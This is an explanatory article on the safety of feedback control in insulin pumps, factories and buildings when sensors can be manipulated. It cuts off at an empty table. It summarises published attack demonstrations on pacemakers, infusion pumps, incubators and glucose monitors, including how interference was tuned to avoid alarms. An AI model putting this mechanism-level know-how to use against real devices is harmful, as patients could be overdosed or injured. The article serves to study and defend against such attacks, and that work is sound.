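# Safety of AI-driven feedback control in medical devices, factories and connected buildings when sensors can be manipulated

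## Feedback loops and the learned parts inside them

Feedback control regulates a process by measuring it, comparing the measurement with a target value and acting to reduce the difference. A household thermostat does this with a thermometer and a boiler. Feedback control also doses insulin for people with diabetes, keeps the liquid in factory tanks at a steady level and runs the heating and ventilation of large buildings, often for days without human intervention. Engineers call it a closed loop because each action changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the new reading influences the next action.

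A controller that works exactly as designed will still do harm if its sensor readings are wrong enough, and someone who can alter those readings can steer the process without touching the controller. Designers now use machine learning to fit some parts of these feedback loops to data instead of writing their rules by hand, which makes it harder to predict how those parts will respond to readings unlike their training data.

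### The parts of a loop

The controlled process is what the loop regulates, such as a patient's glucose, the contents of a tank, or the air in a room. A sensor measures some property of the process. An estimator combines recent measurements to estimate the state of the process, including quantities that no sensor measures. The controller uses that estimate to compute a command, and an actuator, such as a pump, valve or fan, carries it out. Many descriptions treat the estimator as part of the controller and list only the sensor, controller and actuator.

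The value that the controller tries to hold is the setpoint. Write r for the setpoint and y for the reading; the error is then e = r − y. The commonest controller in industry is the PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), which computes its command u from the error:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the constants K until the process settles quickly without oscillating.

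Model predictive control needs more computing. At every cycle, the controller uses a model of the process to search for the sequence of commands that would keep the process closest to its target over some future period. It sends only the first command, waits for the next reading and searches again.

### One cycle in a patient, a tank and a building

Automated insulin delivery (AID) joins a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a dosing algorithm (the controller) and an insulin pump. The CGM is a worn sensor that estimates glucose from the fluid under the skin. About every five minutes it sends a reading to the controller, which may run on a phone or inside the pump. The estimator works out how fast glucose is rising or falling and how much insulin from earlier doses is still active. The controller then computes a dose, the pump delivers it, and the cycle repeats with the next reading.

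*Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security of AI-Enabled Human-Centric* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes a phone app that ran model predictive control. It used a target zone instead of a single setpoint, with a range of 90 to 120 mg/dL by day and 100 to 120 mg/dL at night. The controller penalised glucose above the zone and issued a very small dose every five minutes. In *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), the command instead sets the pump's delivery rate for the next 30 minutes, and the controller recalculates the rate at each new reading.

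The controller for a tank that supplies water to a factory line might have to keep the level at 2 metres while workers downstream draw off varying amounts. If the level sensor reads 1.8 metres, the error is 0.2 and the controller opens the inlet valve a little further. A second later it repeats the calculation. If the outflow stays high, the integral term keeps growing until inflow matches outflow. The estimator may be just a filter that smooths out the effect of surface ripples on the sensor readings.

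A building's heating and ventilation run on several loops at once. When a meeting room fills, carbon dioxide rises, and the ventilation controller opens a damper to let in more outdoor air. In winter that air cools the room. The temperature sensor registers the drop, and a separate controller opens the heating valve. Each loop disturbs the other. Because walls and furniture store heat, the effect of a command may take most of an hour to show.

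Medicine has other closed loops. Some ventilators and oxygen controllers adjust breathing support or the oxygen supply based on the patient's measured blood oxygen. Closed-loop anaesthesia systems set the flow of a sedative using an index that software computes from the brain's electrical activity. Adaptive deep brain stimulators, which treat Parkinson's disease, adjust their stimulation according to signals from their implanted electrodes. Many pacemakers speed up the heart when a motion or breathing sensor indicates exertion.

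### Insulin on board

Insulin acts slowly. Venugopalan and colleagues put its full absorption at up to six hours, so at any moment a patient carries insulin from earlier doses that has not yet done its work. Clinicians call this quantity insulin on board. If the doses were u₁, u₂ and so on, at times t₁, t₂ and so on, then

$$\text{IOB}(t) = \sum_i u_i\, f(t - t_i)$$

where f is the fraction still to act, falling from 1 at the moment of the dose to 0 some hours later.

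A simplified case shows why the controller must subtract insulin on board. Suppose f falls in a straight line over six hours (real curves bend), and the patient took 4 units at noon and 1 unit at two o'clock. At three o'clock, half of the first dose and five sixths of the second remain, about 2.8 units. The CGM reads 170 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 30. Based on the reading alone, the patient would need 2 units. But if the food has already been absorbed, the insulin on board will by itself bring glucose down to about 85. Two more units would send it towards 25, far below 70 mg/dL, the conventional threshold for hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose).

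The controller calculates insulin on board from the pump's records and a standard curve, because no sensor measures it. The result can be wrong if, for example, the thin tube under the skin is blocked and the pump records insulin that never reached the body.

The larger problem is that, as Venugopalan and colleagues point out, no method exists for removing insulin once the pump has delivered it. By contrast, an operator can usually drain an overfilled tank, and opening a window cools an overheated office. Too much insulin can kill within hours, while too little takes days. A controller can correct an underdose by giving more at the next cycle, but after an overdose it can only stop and leave the patient to eat sugar, unless the system also carries a second hormone that raises glucose. This is a large part of why AID researchers worry more about overdosing than underdosing.

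### How much the person still does

A device that only recommends an action leaves the loop open until a person acts. Medtronic (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared MiniMed Go, an app that combines glucose readings with data from a smart insulin pen. The app calculates doses and sends an alert when the user seems to have missed one, but the user decides whether to inject. The user may notice that a bad reading makes no sense, though this check is weak if they have learned to trust the number on the screen.

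Most AID products are hybrid systems, which fall between advice and full automation. The pump adjusts background insulin and corrections by itself, while the user announces meals and gives the mealtime dose. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Niu and Lam, 2025) describes this as the common pattern among available products. *Fully closed-loop systems* (2026), a review of systems that work without meal announcements, also describes commercial hybrids as dependent on these announcements. They are needed because insulin acts slowly, so a dose given after a meal shows up in the readings is already late.

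Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, summarises a trial of MiniMed's experimental Vivera algorithm in 24 adults with type 1 diabetes, who spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing when they liked. Time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, averaged 82.3% with every meal announced, 73.8% with none announced and 76.7% when announcing was optional. Participants spent about two hours a day less in range when they announced no meals than when they announced them all. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed at 0.2% to 0.3% throughout. The participants already had well-controlled diabetes, so the algorithm may perform less well in other patients.

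Researchers have only recently tried to define "fully closed loop". Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports on a roadmap from the charity Breakthrough T1D that requires such a system to work without users having to announce meals or activity. The system must also keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time, and glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. Higher classes require 70% and 90% of the time in the 70 to 140 mg/dL range.

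These are standards for ordinary use. Under full automation, the user no longer announces meals, so the CGM becomes the main evidence that a meal has happened. The glucose averages do not capture this dependence, which matters when readings are false.

### Where learning can sit

The most studied use of learning is prediction. A model forecasts glucose some minutes ahead from recent readings, often with insulin doses and carbohydrates, so that the controller can act before glucose changes. Cinar, van den Boom and Maleshkova (2026), in *A Review on Machine Learning Approaches for the Prediction of Glucose Levels*, found 23 forecasting studies that used deep learning (neural networks with many layers), 16 that combined several models and only 5 that used older methods. Forecasts were best up to an hour ahead, and error grows quickly as they extend further into the future. One network in their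 comparison had a root-mean-square error of about 16 mg/dL at 30 minutes, 31 at an hour and 47 at two hours. The equivalent in a building would be a forecast of tomorrow morning's heating load.

A neural network can also choose the action, computing the command directly from the state of the process. Its designers may train it to copy an existing controller, and it should then behave much like the original on familiar inputs. They may instead let it develop its own strategy by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Trial and error can produce a way of running a tank or a cooling plant that no engineer would have written down, which makes the method attractive but also makes the resulting controller hard to vouch for.

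A third use is to spot when something has gone wrong. To detect meals that users had failed to announce, Ngabonziza and colleagues turned stretches of glucose and insulin data into greyscale images and trained a classifier for each patient to tell unannounced snacks from periods without food. The work drew on 55 snacks from five people, so it demonstrates a technique but gives little evidence of how well such a detector would serve a wider population. The underlying controller was still ordinary model predictive control, although the paper calls the whole system "AI-enabled", so that label doesn't reliably show which part of a loop, if any, was trained on data.

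Finally, a system can adjust its own parameters over weeks. An AID algorithm may revise its estimate of how much insulin a person needs each day, and a learning thermostat may learn how long a house takes to warm up and start the boiler accordingly. These changes are slow and easy to overlook, and a parameter fitted to bad readings continues to affect doses after the readings become accurate again.

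### What products used in 2025 and 2026

Venugopalan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated insulin delivery (AID) system used deep neural networks. Existing systems relied on methods such as linear regression and model predictive control, whose decisions people could check against physiology.

The statement no longer holds for research systems, and it was arguably already too broad. UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency study finds* describes a trial in 15 adults of a neural network that reproduced an existing dosing algorithm with far less computation and almost identical time in range. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults spent seven days at home using a network small enough for existing pump hardware. A 40-person home trial of the same algorithm family, AIDANET, began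 in September 2025, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET, an Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*. Isaacs also refers to neural-network systems "in phase 3 trials". The registry entry for the AIDANET trial lists its phase as "not applicable", as is usual for devices, so she may mean late-stage testing.

Products on sale are harder to judge, because manufacturers seldom disclose what kind of model they use.

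- Control-IQ+, the hybrid algorithm in Tandem's pumps, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, as Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi Now FDA Cleared as World’s First and Only Tubeless AID* explains, but the company does not name the method of prediction.
- MiniMed (2026), the successor to Medtronic's diabetes business, advertises corrections every five minutes and detection of missed meals in its newly cleared patch pump, again without naming a method. Its fully closed-loop technology is still investigational.
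- Beta Bionics (2026) has submitted a new dosing algorithm to the FDA and has not publicly described the type of model.
- The twiist system works from background rates and insulin sensitivities programmed for each user, according to Bellini, who places it close to Control-IQ+ in design.

Insulet, which makes the Omnipod pumps, has come closest to announcing a learned controller. It says it trained its fully closed-loop algorithm for type 2 diabetes on real and simulated patient data, which could describe a deep network or something much simpler. A trial of up to 350 adults is under way, and the company plans to launch in 2028. So the 2024 claim probably still held for products on sale in late 2026, but the evidence is mostly that manufacturers haven't said otherwise.

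In factories and buildings, PID controllers still do most of the routine work. Refineries have also used model predictive control for decades, with models that engineers fit to tests on the plant. In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR reported that a learned controller, trained by trial and error, had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days. Google first used neural networks to recommend cooling settings to the operators of its data centres. In 2018 it announced that the system had closed the loop by applying settings directly, using sensor data collected every five minutes, with operators supervising. Both reports come from the companies involved, and neither indicates how common such controllers are.

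### Safety and security

Safety means freedom from harm, whatever the cause, and security means resistance to an adversary. The two fields developed separately. Safety engineers estimate how often components fail and design for those failures, while security engineers assume an opponent who looks for the weakest point and chooses when to attack. Niu and Lam keep this distinction by dividing threats to AID into unintended failures and malicious attacks, and they note that many earlier reviews dealt with only one of them.

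Safety and security are difficult to separate in a closed loop, because a security failure can lead to physical injury within hours. Venugopalan and colleagues therefore set a clinical goal for security, which is that a patient should spend less than 4% of the time in hypoglycaemia even under attack. Their definition of security also covers inadvertent errors, which a safety engineer would consider a safety problem.

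Accidental errors and attacks overlap most clearly at the sensor. A patient who lies on a continuous glucose monitor can press on the tissue around it and cause a falsely low reading. An attacker could produce the same reading by interfering with the data. In both cases, the controller performs the same calculation and cuts the insulin.

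## What sensor manipulation is, and how it differs from a fault

Sensor manipulation means deliberately causing a controller to receive false or misleading readings. A sensor fault also produces false readings, because the sensor has a defect, drifts or loses its signal. It differs from manipulation only in that nobody intends it. An attacker can get a false value into a control loop in several ways, which call for different defences.

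### Where the falsehood enters

A measurement passes through several stages between the process and the controller's calculation, and an attacker can interfere at any of them.

| Entry point | Example | Does a secure data link stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The physical quantity at the sensor | Someone warms a room's temperature sensor with a hairdryer | No |
| The analogue signal inside the sensor | Radio interference adds a voltage to a probe's wire | No |
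| The digital link | Someone forges a glucose monitor's wireless messages | Yes, if the receiver verifies the sender and rejects old messages |
| The stored history | Malware edits past readings on a phone | No, because the data has already arrived |
| The process itself | Someone chooses a meal so that true readings mislead a dosing model | No |

The digital link is the easiest of these to protect, but encryption alone does not stop replay, in which an attacker sends earlier, normal-looking readings in place of current ones. Niu and Lam explain that the attacker can record and resend a message without decrypting it, so the receiver must also check that each message is new. In a smart home, an attacker with access to an unprotected link could report that a door opened when it did not.

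Stored history matters because a controller rarely acts on one reading. An insulin pump controller, for example, calculates the glucose trend from earlier readings and the insulin still active in the body from earlier doses. Someone who deletes a dose from the record can cause an overdose even if every glucose reading is correct. This falsifies a record rather than a reading, but the controller uses both in the same calculation.

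Other attacks can harm a patient without false sensor data. A forged command bypasses the controller and goes to the actuator. Niu and Lam describe how an engineer at a 2012 security conference showed that an insulin pump could be made to deliver a fatal dose from 300 feet away, without changing any glucose reading. Commands are also vulnerable as analogue signals. According to *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022), interference on the wires to a motor could turn it and open a smart lock, because an actuator responds to whatever signal arrives. Jamming blocks readings without falsifying them, and software compromise changes the controller's calculation.

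Jamming can turn into sensor manipulation if the controller interprets silence as a measurement. One of the infusion pumps described below had this weakness.

### A model of the analogue signal

Sensors vary enormously, but most process their signals in a similar way. A transducer converts heat, light or sound into a small voltage. An amplifier enlarges it, a filter removes noise, and a converter turns the result into a number. A 2020 survey by Yan, Shin and colleagues, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), describes each stage by a function:

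$$x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i, n_i)$$

Here xᵢ is the signal entering stage i and nᵢ is the noise at that stage. Chaining all the stages together gives the final reading, y = f(x₁, n), where x₁ is the physical stimulus and n lists the noise at every stage. An attack adds a second list, a′:

$$y = f(x_1,\; n + a')$$

Each entry in a′ depends on the signal the attacker emits and on how well that part of the circuit picks it up. A wire, for example, can act as an unintended antenna. The equation adds the attacker's signal to ordinary noise, and later stages cannot separate the two. Yan and colleagues call this a "chain of blind trust" because every component treats its input as valid.

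Getting a signal into the circuit is usually not enough. Radio interference oscillates far too quickly to resemble a temperature, so the attacker also has to convert it into something that does. Amplifiers can do this by accident. A real amplifier is slightly nonlinear, which means that its output includes a small term proportional to the square of its input. If the interference is a cos ωt, then

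$$(a\cos\omega t)^2 = \frac{a^2}{2} + \frac{a^2}{2}\cos 2\omega t$$

The filter removes the second term, which oscillates quickly, but the first term is constant, so it passes through and biases the reading. The attacker adjusts the size of the bias by changing the strength of the interference.

Yan and colleagues distinguish two aims: denial of service, which leaves the sensor without usable readings, and spoofing, which produces readings that look legitimate but are wrong. They exclude attacks such as pointing a hairdryer at a thermostat, because the sensor correctly reports the temperature of the heated air and no improvement to its circuit would help. That exclusion makes sense for a sensor designer, but someone responsible for the whole control loop still has to deal with the hairdryer, because the heating will shut off and the room will go cold.

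The model also helps defenders, because an attack fails if the designer blocks any one of the steps it needs. But progress towards a general method has been slow. In another *SoK* five years later, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) still described the understanding of sensor hardware vulnerabilities as fragmented.

### Demonstrations on medical equipment

Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013), in *Ghost Talk*, tested whether low-power electromagnetic interference could forge heart signals in the sensing leads of a pacemaker and three implantable defibrillators. A pacemaker withholds its pulse when it senses a natural heartbeat, so a forged heartbeat can stop it from pacing a heart that needs pacing. In open air, interference stopped the pacing in all four devices, at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. One defibrillator also registered a dangerous rhythm that did not exist and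 delivered a shock, at a median maximum distance of 1.67 metres.

The body provides a lot of protection against this. When the researchers submerged the devices and leads in salt water, which approximates human tissue, they could not stop the pacing. With only the tips of the leads submerged, they had to be within about 5 cm to stop it. They also implanted one defibrillator in a synthetic human body and stopped its pacing from up to 8 cm away, though they made only two attempts. The study showed that the analogue wiring was an entry point, but it gives little reason to think someone could stop a patient's pacemaker from across a room.

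Equipment outside the body has less protection. Foo Kune and colleagues connected an electrocardiogram machine to a simulator imitating a patient in ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes. When they transmitted interference, the machine showed a pulse of 66 beats per minute. They had made the manipulation easier by leaving two leads disconnected within 5 cm of their antenna.

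In *This ain’t your dose*, Park, Son and colleagues (2016) tested two infusion pumps, which push fluid into a vein at a set rate. Each had a drop sensor, in which falling drops interrupt an infrared beam. The researchers shone an infrared laser into the sensors, saturating them so that real drops no longer changed their output. The first pump counted no drops and sped up. By varying the light, the researchers could also imitate falling drops, which slowed the pump. Over ten minutes, they delivered between 0.65 and 3.33 times the intended volume without setting off the alarm.

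The second pump also slowed down when it counted imitation drops, but it kept to its set speed when its sensor was saturated, so the interference could only cause underdosing. Saturating the sensor affected the two pumps differently because they responded differently to detecting no drops.

Park and colleagues also found a gap in a published set of safety requirements for infusion pumps. The requirements included an alarm if the measured flow exceeded the set rate by more than 10% for more than 15 minutes, but they did not cover manipulation of the flow sensor. An alarm that relies on this sensor will not sound if the sensor is manipulated to hide the excess flow.

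Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Trick or Heat?*, used the amplifier effect described above to control an infant incubator's temperature. The incubator adjusts its heating to hold the infant's skin at a chosen temperature. When interference from 1.9 metres away lowered the skin reading, the controller turned up the heat, and the cabin reached 38.5 °C in less than ten minutes. When interference from 1 metre away raised the reading, the cabin cooled from 36 °C to 29 °C, close to room temperature.

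Neither attack set off an alarm. One alarm compared the skin reading with the chosen temperature and sounded if they differed by more than 1 °C. An attacker could stay below that limit by increasing the interference slowly while the heater compensated. A second alarm used a separate air sensor and sounded above 38.5 °C, which limited how far the heating attack could go without alerting staff. There was no equivalent alarm for a cold cabin. The temperature took about 30 minutes to fall below 32 °C, whereas nurses commonly check a stable newborn's temperature every four hours.

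The same technique worked on thermometers that laboratories and clinics use to monitor vaccines and biological samples. Tu and colleagues could raise one thermometer's reading from 26 °C to 49 °C, or lower it to 20 °C, from half a metre away. No controller acts on such a reading directly, but staff misled by it might throw away good vaccine or use a spoiled batch.

### Why encryption does not help a deceived sensor

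Encryption hides a message from outsiders, and authentication lets the receiver verify who sent it and that nobody has altered it. Both are applied after the sensor has converted its signal to digital form. If interference raises the voltage from a temperature probe before that conversion, the sensor digitises the wrong value and sends it with a valid signature. The controller's signature check then passes, because the message did come from the sensor.

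*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) argues that cryptography has mostly solved secure communication between digital interfaces, but that nothing can authenticate the measurement itself. Putting the sensor and converter on a single chip does not remove the problem. Researchers have used sound to falsify the output of motion sensors that were sealed inside chips and had only a digital connection to the outside.

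Secure communication is still necessary, because forging messages is often easier than interfering with a circuit. Niu and Lam cite a 2017 experiment on the Dexcom G4, an older continuous glucose monitor whose wireless protocol used no cryptography. The researchers could forge its readings with inexpensive radio equipment.

### A sleeper's weight and a chosen meal

A sleeper's weight on a CGM can make it read falsely low. Niu and Lam class this as an unintended failure, and it fits the definition of a fault because the sleeper does not intend to mislead the controller. If someone else pressed on the sensor to make the pump withhold insulin, that would be manipulation. Clinicians usually attribute the low reading to reduced circulation around the sensor. If they are right, glucose at the sensor may really be low while blood glucose is normal, much as the air around the heated thermostat really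 is warm.

The meal is harder to classify. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the CGM, but their threat model includes an attacker who serves a person food with carefully calculated amounts of carbohydrate, for instance at a restaurant. The food changes the person's glucose, the CGM measures the change correctly, and a learned dosing model responds with a harmful dose.

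Every reading in that case is true, but it still counts as sensor manipulation under the wider definition because the attacker has arranged readings that mislead the controller. A more accurate sensor, or a second sensor that confirms the first, will not help, because the weakness is in the dosing model. An ordinary meal with the same carbohydrates would have the same effect, so designers have a reason to fix the weakness even if they consider a malicious cook unlikely.

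### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

A defective batch of sensors is a fault under any definition, and one such batch has led to more reported harm than all known attack demonstrations. Abbott (2025) announced on 24 November that internal testing had found some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that could give falsely low glucose readings. The company traced the defect to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line were in the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used. By the time of the announcement, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, including 57 in the United States, and seven deaths, all outside the United States.

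The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued an early alert on 2 December and on 4 February 2026 classified the recall as Class I, its most serious category. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* gives updated figures of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem that Abbott had reported by 7 January 2026. Such reports do not establish that a false reading caused the harm in every case.

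Abbott asked patients to check their sensors' serial numbers and throw away any affected ones. It also advised them to use a blood glucose meter whenever readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. The advice about the meter is sensible, but it depends on the patient noticing a mismatch, and these sensors are meant to replace routine blood tests.

The FDA describes harm that comes from patients' own decisions. A patient who sees a falsely low glucose reading may eat carbohydrates they do not need, or skip or delay insulin, and their glucose, which was never low, then rises. In an AID system, this can occur without any decision by the patient, because the controller withholds insulin whenever it receives a low reading.

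Some of the affected sensors may have been connected to pumps, since the FDA's notice includes instructions for users of a connected insulin delivery device. The 860 injuries and seven deaths show that false readings can do serious harm at scale, but the notice doesn't count injuries from automatic dosing separately, so it is unclear how much of the harm happened in closed loops. These sensors read too low, which leads to too little insulin. A batch that read too high would be more dangerous in an AID system, because the controller could overdose the patient.

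### What intent changes

The controller responds to a false reading in the same way whether a fault or an attack caused it. A safeguard that limits the damage therefore works against both, and its designer does not need to know which is more likely.

Intent matters when estimating the risk. Let d be the error in a reading and H(d) the harm that follows from it. For a fault, an engineer can estimate the probability p(d) of each error from testing and field reports, and then calculate the average harm:

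$$R_{\text{fault}} = \sum_d p(d)\,H(d)$$

An attacker chooses the error. If S is the set of errors that the attacker can produce without being detected, the harm to plan for is the worst in that set:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \max_{d \in S} H(d)$$

Both expressions contain H, so an action limit that reduces H for every error reduces both. Better manufacturing lowers p but does little to stop an attacker. A good detector shrinks S, but the worst error that remains may still be serious. The second expression describes what a successful attack could do but leaves out how likely one is, since an attacker may lack the access or knowledge to succeed.

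Unlike a fault, sensor manipulation can be designed to avoid detection. Tu and colleagues describe an earlier accident in which an incubator overheated and a baby died. The alarm had sounded, but the nurses did not hear it in the noisy unit. In the laboratory attack on an incubator, researchers adjusted the interference so that no alarm would sound. An attacker can also wait until a patient is asleep, or try again after the first attempt fails. Some faults go undetected too. The Libre sensors, for example, gave wrong readings that were plausible enough for people to act on.

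Intent also affects how much protection a second sensor provides. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand days, and the failures are independent, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who can reach both sensors, or to some faults, such as when both sensors come from the same defective batch.

### The record of attacks on patients

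The public record contains no confirmed case of someone maliciously manipulating a patient's device through its sensors. Niu and Lam list 16 documented attacks on AID and related systems, from a literature search that ran to February 2025. Researchers demonstrated eleven of them in experiments and described three in theory. The other two are a recall and a safety notification from Medtronic. Both concerned weaknesses that could let someone nearby control a pump with forged commands, and neither records an attack on a patient. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in 2019 that researchers had openly carried out physical signal-injection attacks only in laboratories.

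The lack of confirmed cases suggests that such attacks are rare, but it is not strong evidence that none has happened. A successful attack could look like an ordinary sensor fault, and patients throw away most CGM sensors after a week or two. Stuxnet is a well-documented industrial case. This malware replayed normal readings while it damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant.

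## How a false reading moves the controlled process

A feedback controller holds its sensor's reading at the setpoint. If the reading is wrong by a constant amount, the process ends up wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction. A thermostat set to 20 °C that reads 3 °C too high will keep the room at 17 °C while its display shows 20 °C.

### Where the process settles

Let x be the true value, y the reading and r the setpoint, and suppose the sensor adds a constant bias b, so that y = x + b. Suppose also that the controller has integral action, which means that its command includes the accumulated error, as in the PID formula. Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides, outlines a proof that if such a loop settles, its error must be zero. If the error settled at any other value, the integral would keep growing and the command would keep changing, so the loop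 would not have settled. The controller's error is r − y, so

$$y = r \quad\Rightarrow\quad x + b = r \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = r - b$$

At that point the controller has no measured error left to correct, and its display looks normal. Better tuning only brings the process to the wrong value sooner. The result also holds for nonlinear processes, provided the loop is stable and the actuator is strong enough to bring the process to r − b.

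### Why good control makes this worse

A more general formula covers sensor errors that change over time, outside disturbances, and controllers without integral action:

$$x = T(r - n) + S\,d$$

Here n is the sensor error, so y = x + n, and a constant bias is the case n = b. The symbol d now stands for the change that outside influences would cause in the process if no controller corrected it, such as the cooling from an open window. S and T depend on the loop gain L, which measures how strongly the controller and process together respond to an error. They turn the error r − x − n into L(r − x − n), and the disturbance adds d:

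$$x = L(r - x - n) + d$$

Solving for x gives the formula, with

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad S + T = 1$$

Engineers call S the sensitivity function and T the complementary sensitivity function. Schuster (2023) derives the same relation in *Multivariable Robust Control*. Åström and *Control Theory Tutorial* add the disturbance before the process instead of after it, which changes the last term but not the effect of sensor error.

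With a loop gain of 9, S is 0.1 and T is 0.9. An open window that would have cooled a room by 5 °C cools it by only 0.5 °C, but a sensor that reads 5 °C too high causes the controller to lower the room's temperature by 4.5 °C. Raising the gain to 99 reduces the window's effect to 0.05 °C but increases the effect of the sensor error to 4.95 °C. Because S and T add up to 1, no tuning can make both small at the same frequency. Integral action makes L infinite for constant signals, so S is 0, T is 1 and x = r − n, as before.

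Adding n to both sides of the formula gives the reading itself:

$$y = T\,r + S\,(d + n)$$

The controller therefore removes a bias from the reading just as it would remove a real disturbance. It does so by moving the process.

The loop gain also depends on how quickly a signal changes. Schuster recommends a large gain for slow changes, to reject disturbances, and a small one for fast changes, to avoid reacting to sensor noise. Jitter from second to second then has little effect, and smoothing the readings reduces it further. An offset that lasts for hours has almost its full effect, and smoothing does not remove it.

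### An insulin dose from a false reading

Suppose a patient's true glucose is 120 mg/dL, the CGM reads 170 and the target is 110. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, more than in the earlier example. A simple controller divides the error by 50:

$$\frac{170-110}{50} = 1.2 \text{ units}, \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{120-110}{50} = 0.2 \text{ units}$$

The 1.2 units of insulin lower glucose by 60 mg/dL, so it falls towards 60 mg/dL, which is below the threshold for hypoglycaemia. That level equals the target minus the bias (r − b = 110 − 50). If the bias persists when glucose reaches 60 mg/dL, the CGM will read 110 mg/dL, which is the target.

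This idealised calculation assumes one dose, no food and a straight-line response to insulin. Food can hide the overdose for a while. If a meal will still add 40 mg/dL, glucose heads towards 100 instead of 60. The CGM will then read 150, and the controller will order another 0.8 units, which again sends glucose towards 60.

The controller must subtract insulin on board, the insulin still active from earlier doses, because the CGM will still read about 170 five minutes after the dose. A controller that ignored earlier doses would give another 1.2 units, and if the reading stayed at 170, it would give 14.4 units within an hour. Subtracting insulin on board prevents this, but it doesn't remove the error caused by the bias. If the patient already had 1 unit on board, the controller would give only 0.2 units, but the combined 1.2 units would still lower glucose to 60.

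A cap on each dose slows the fall in glucose. At 0.1 units per five-minute cycle, the pump needs about an hour to deliver 1.2 units. A cap on the total dose can also limit how far glucose falls. With at most 0.5 units, it would fall toward 95.

Sensor lag makes the reading less accurate while glucose is changing. If the CGM lags blood glucose by 10 minutes and glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, the reading will be about 20 mg/dL too high, in addition to the bias. The controller may then reduce insulin too late, and glucose can fall below the level where it would otherwise have settled. The lag has no effect once glucose stops changing.

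The body also resists severely low blood glucose by releasing stored glucose. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) acknowledges that its simulation, which assumes a linear response to insulin, cannot reliably predict this. The 60 mg/dL figure therefore shows the direction and rough size of the effect but is not a forecast for a real patient.

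*Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor* (Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) simulated a complete insulin loop with a 10-minute sensor lag, delayed insulin absorption and a pump that could not remove insulin. The PID controller targeted 100 mg/dL. One hour into the simulation, the virtual patient ate 75 grams of carbohydrate and the attacker began adding a bias that rose gradually towards 40 mg/dL. True glucose fell dangerously low while the reading stayed near the target, as the formula predicts. The simulation used one virtual patient and a linearised model, so it supports the mechanism but gives little indication of how often or how badly real patients would be affected.

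A bias of 40 or 50 mg/dL is large. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Glycogen Storage Diseases* (2026) cites an average bias of 15 mg/dL in adults with one glycogen storage disease, rising to nearly 20 during hypoglycaemia. These patients were not using insulin loops, but the figures give a sense of scale. With a target of 110, a steady bias of 20 would leave glucose at about 90, which is safe. It would be more dangerous in someone whose glucose was already low, because a reading of 63 could mean a true value of about 45.

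A system that also delivers glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, does not fully protect against low glucose if it relies on the same sensor. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (2016) mentions a trial in which glucagon was less effective at preventing lows when falsely high readings delayed its delivery.

Even a small bias in meter readings can affect a patient's long-term average glucose. *Clinical Impact of Blood Glucose Monitoring Accuracy* (Campos-Náñez, Fortwaengler and Breton, 2017) simulated 30 days of insulin pump therapy with models of 43 commercial fingerstick meters. Meters that read systematically higher led to lower HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months, and the bias also affected the number of severe lows. The simulated patients used meter readings to choose their doses, so this effect does not require a closed loop.

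### How long until harm

A tank with a base area of 1 m² has 0.3 m of free height left. Water flows in 0.6 m³ per hour faster than it flows out, and the level reading has frozen, so the controller does not register the rise. With A for the base area, h for the free height and q for the net inflow, the tank overflows after

$$t = \frac{A\,h}{q} = \frac{1 \times 0.3}{0.6} = 0.5 \text{ hours}$$

These 30 minutes are the time to hazard, which runs from the start of the false reading until the process crosses a dangerous limit, if nobody intervenes. The whole response has to fit inside it:

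$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

If an operator checks the tank every 20 minutes and needs 5 minutes to find the problem and 3 more to close a manual valve, the response takes up to 28 minutes. That leaves as little as 2 minutes to spare.

The calculation assumes a constant net inflow. If the reading froze below the setpoint, the error would stay constant, the controller's integral term would keep growing, and the inlet valve would open further. At double the net inflow, the tank would overflow in 15 minutes.

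In automated insulin delivery (AID), it is too late to prevent an overdose by the time glucose becomes dangerous, because the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Niu and Lam similarly say there is little time to stop an attack before it affects drug delivery.

### Patterns of manipulation

The table compares a constant bias with other patterns of false readings, which can come from faults as well as attacks. In the formulas, c is the rate at which an error grows and k is a multiplying factor.

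| Pattern | What the controller receives | Effect on the process | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
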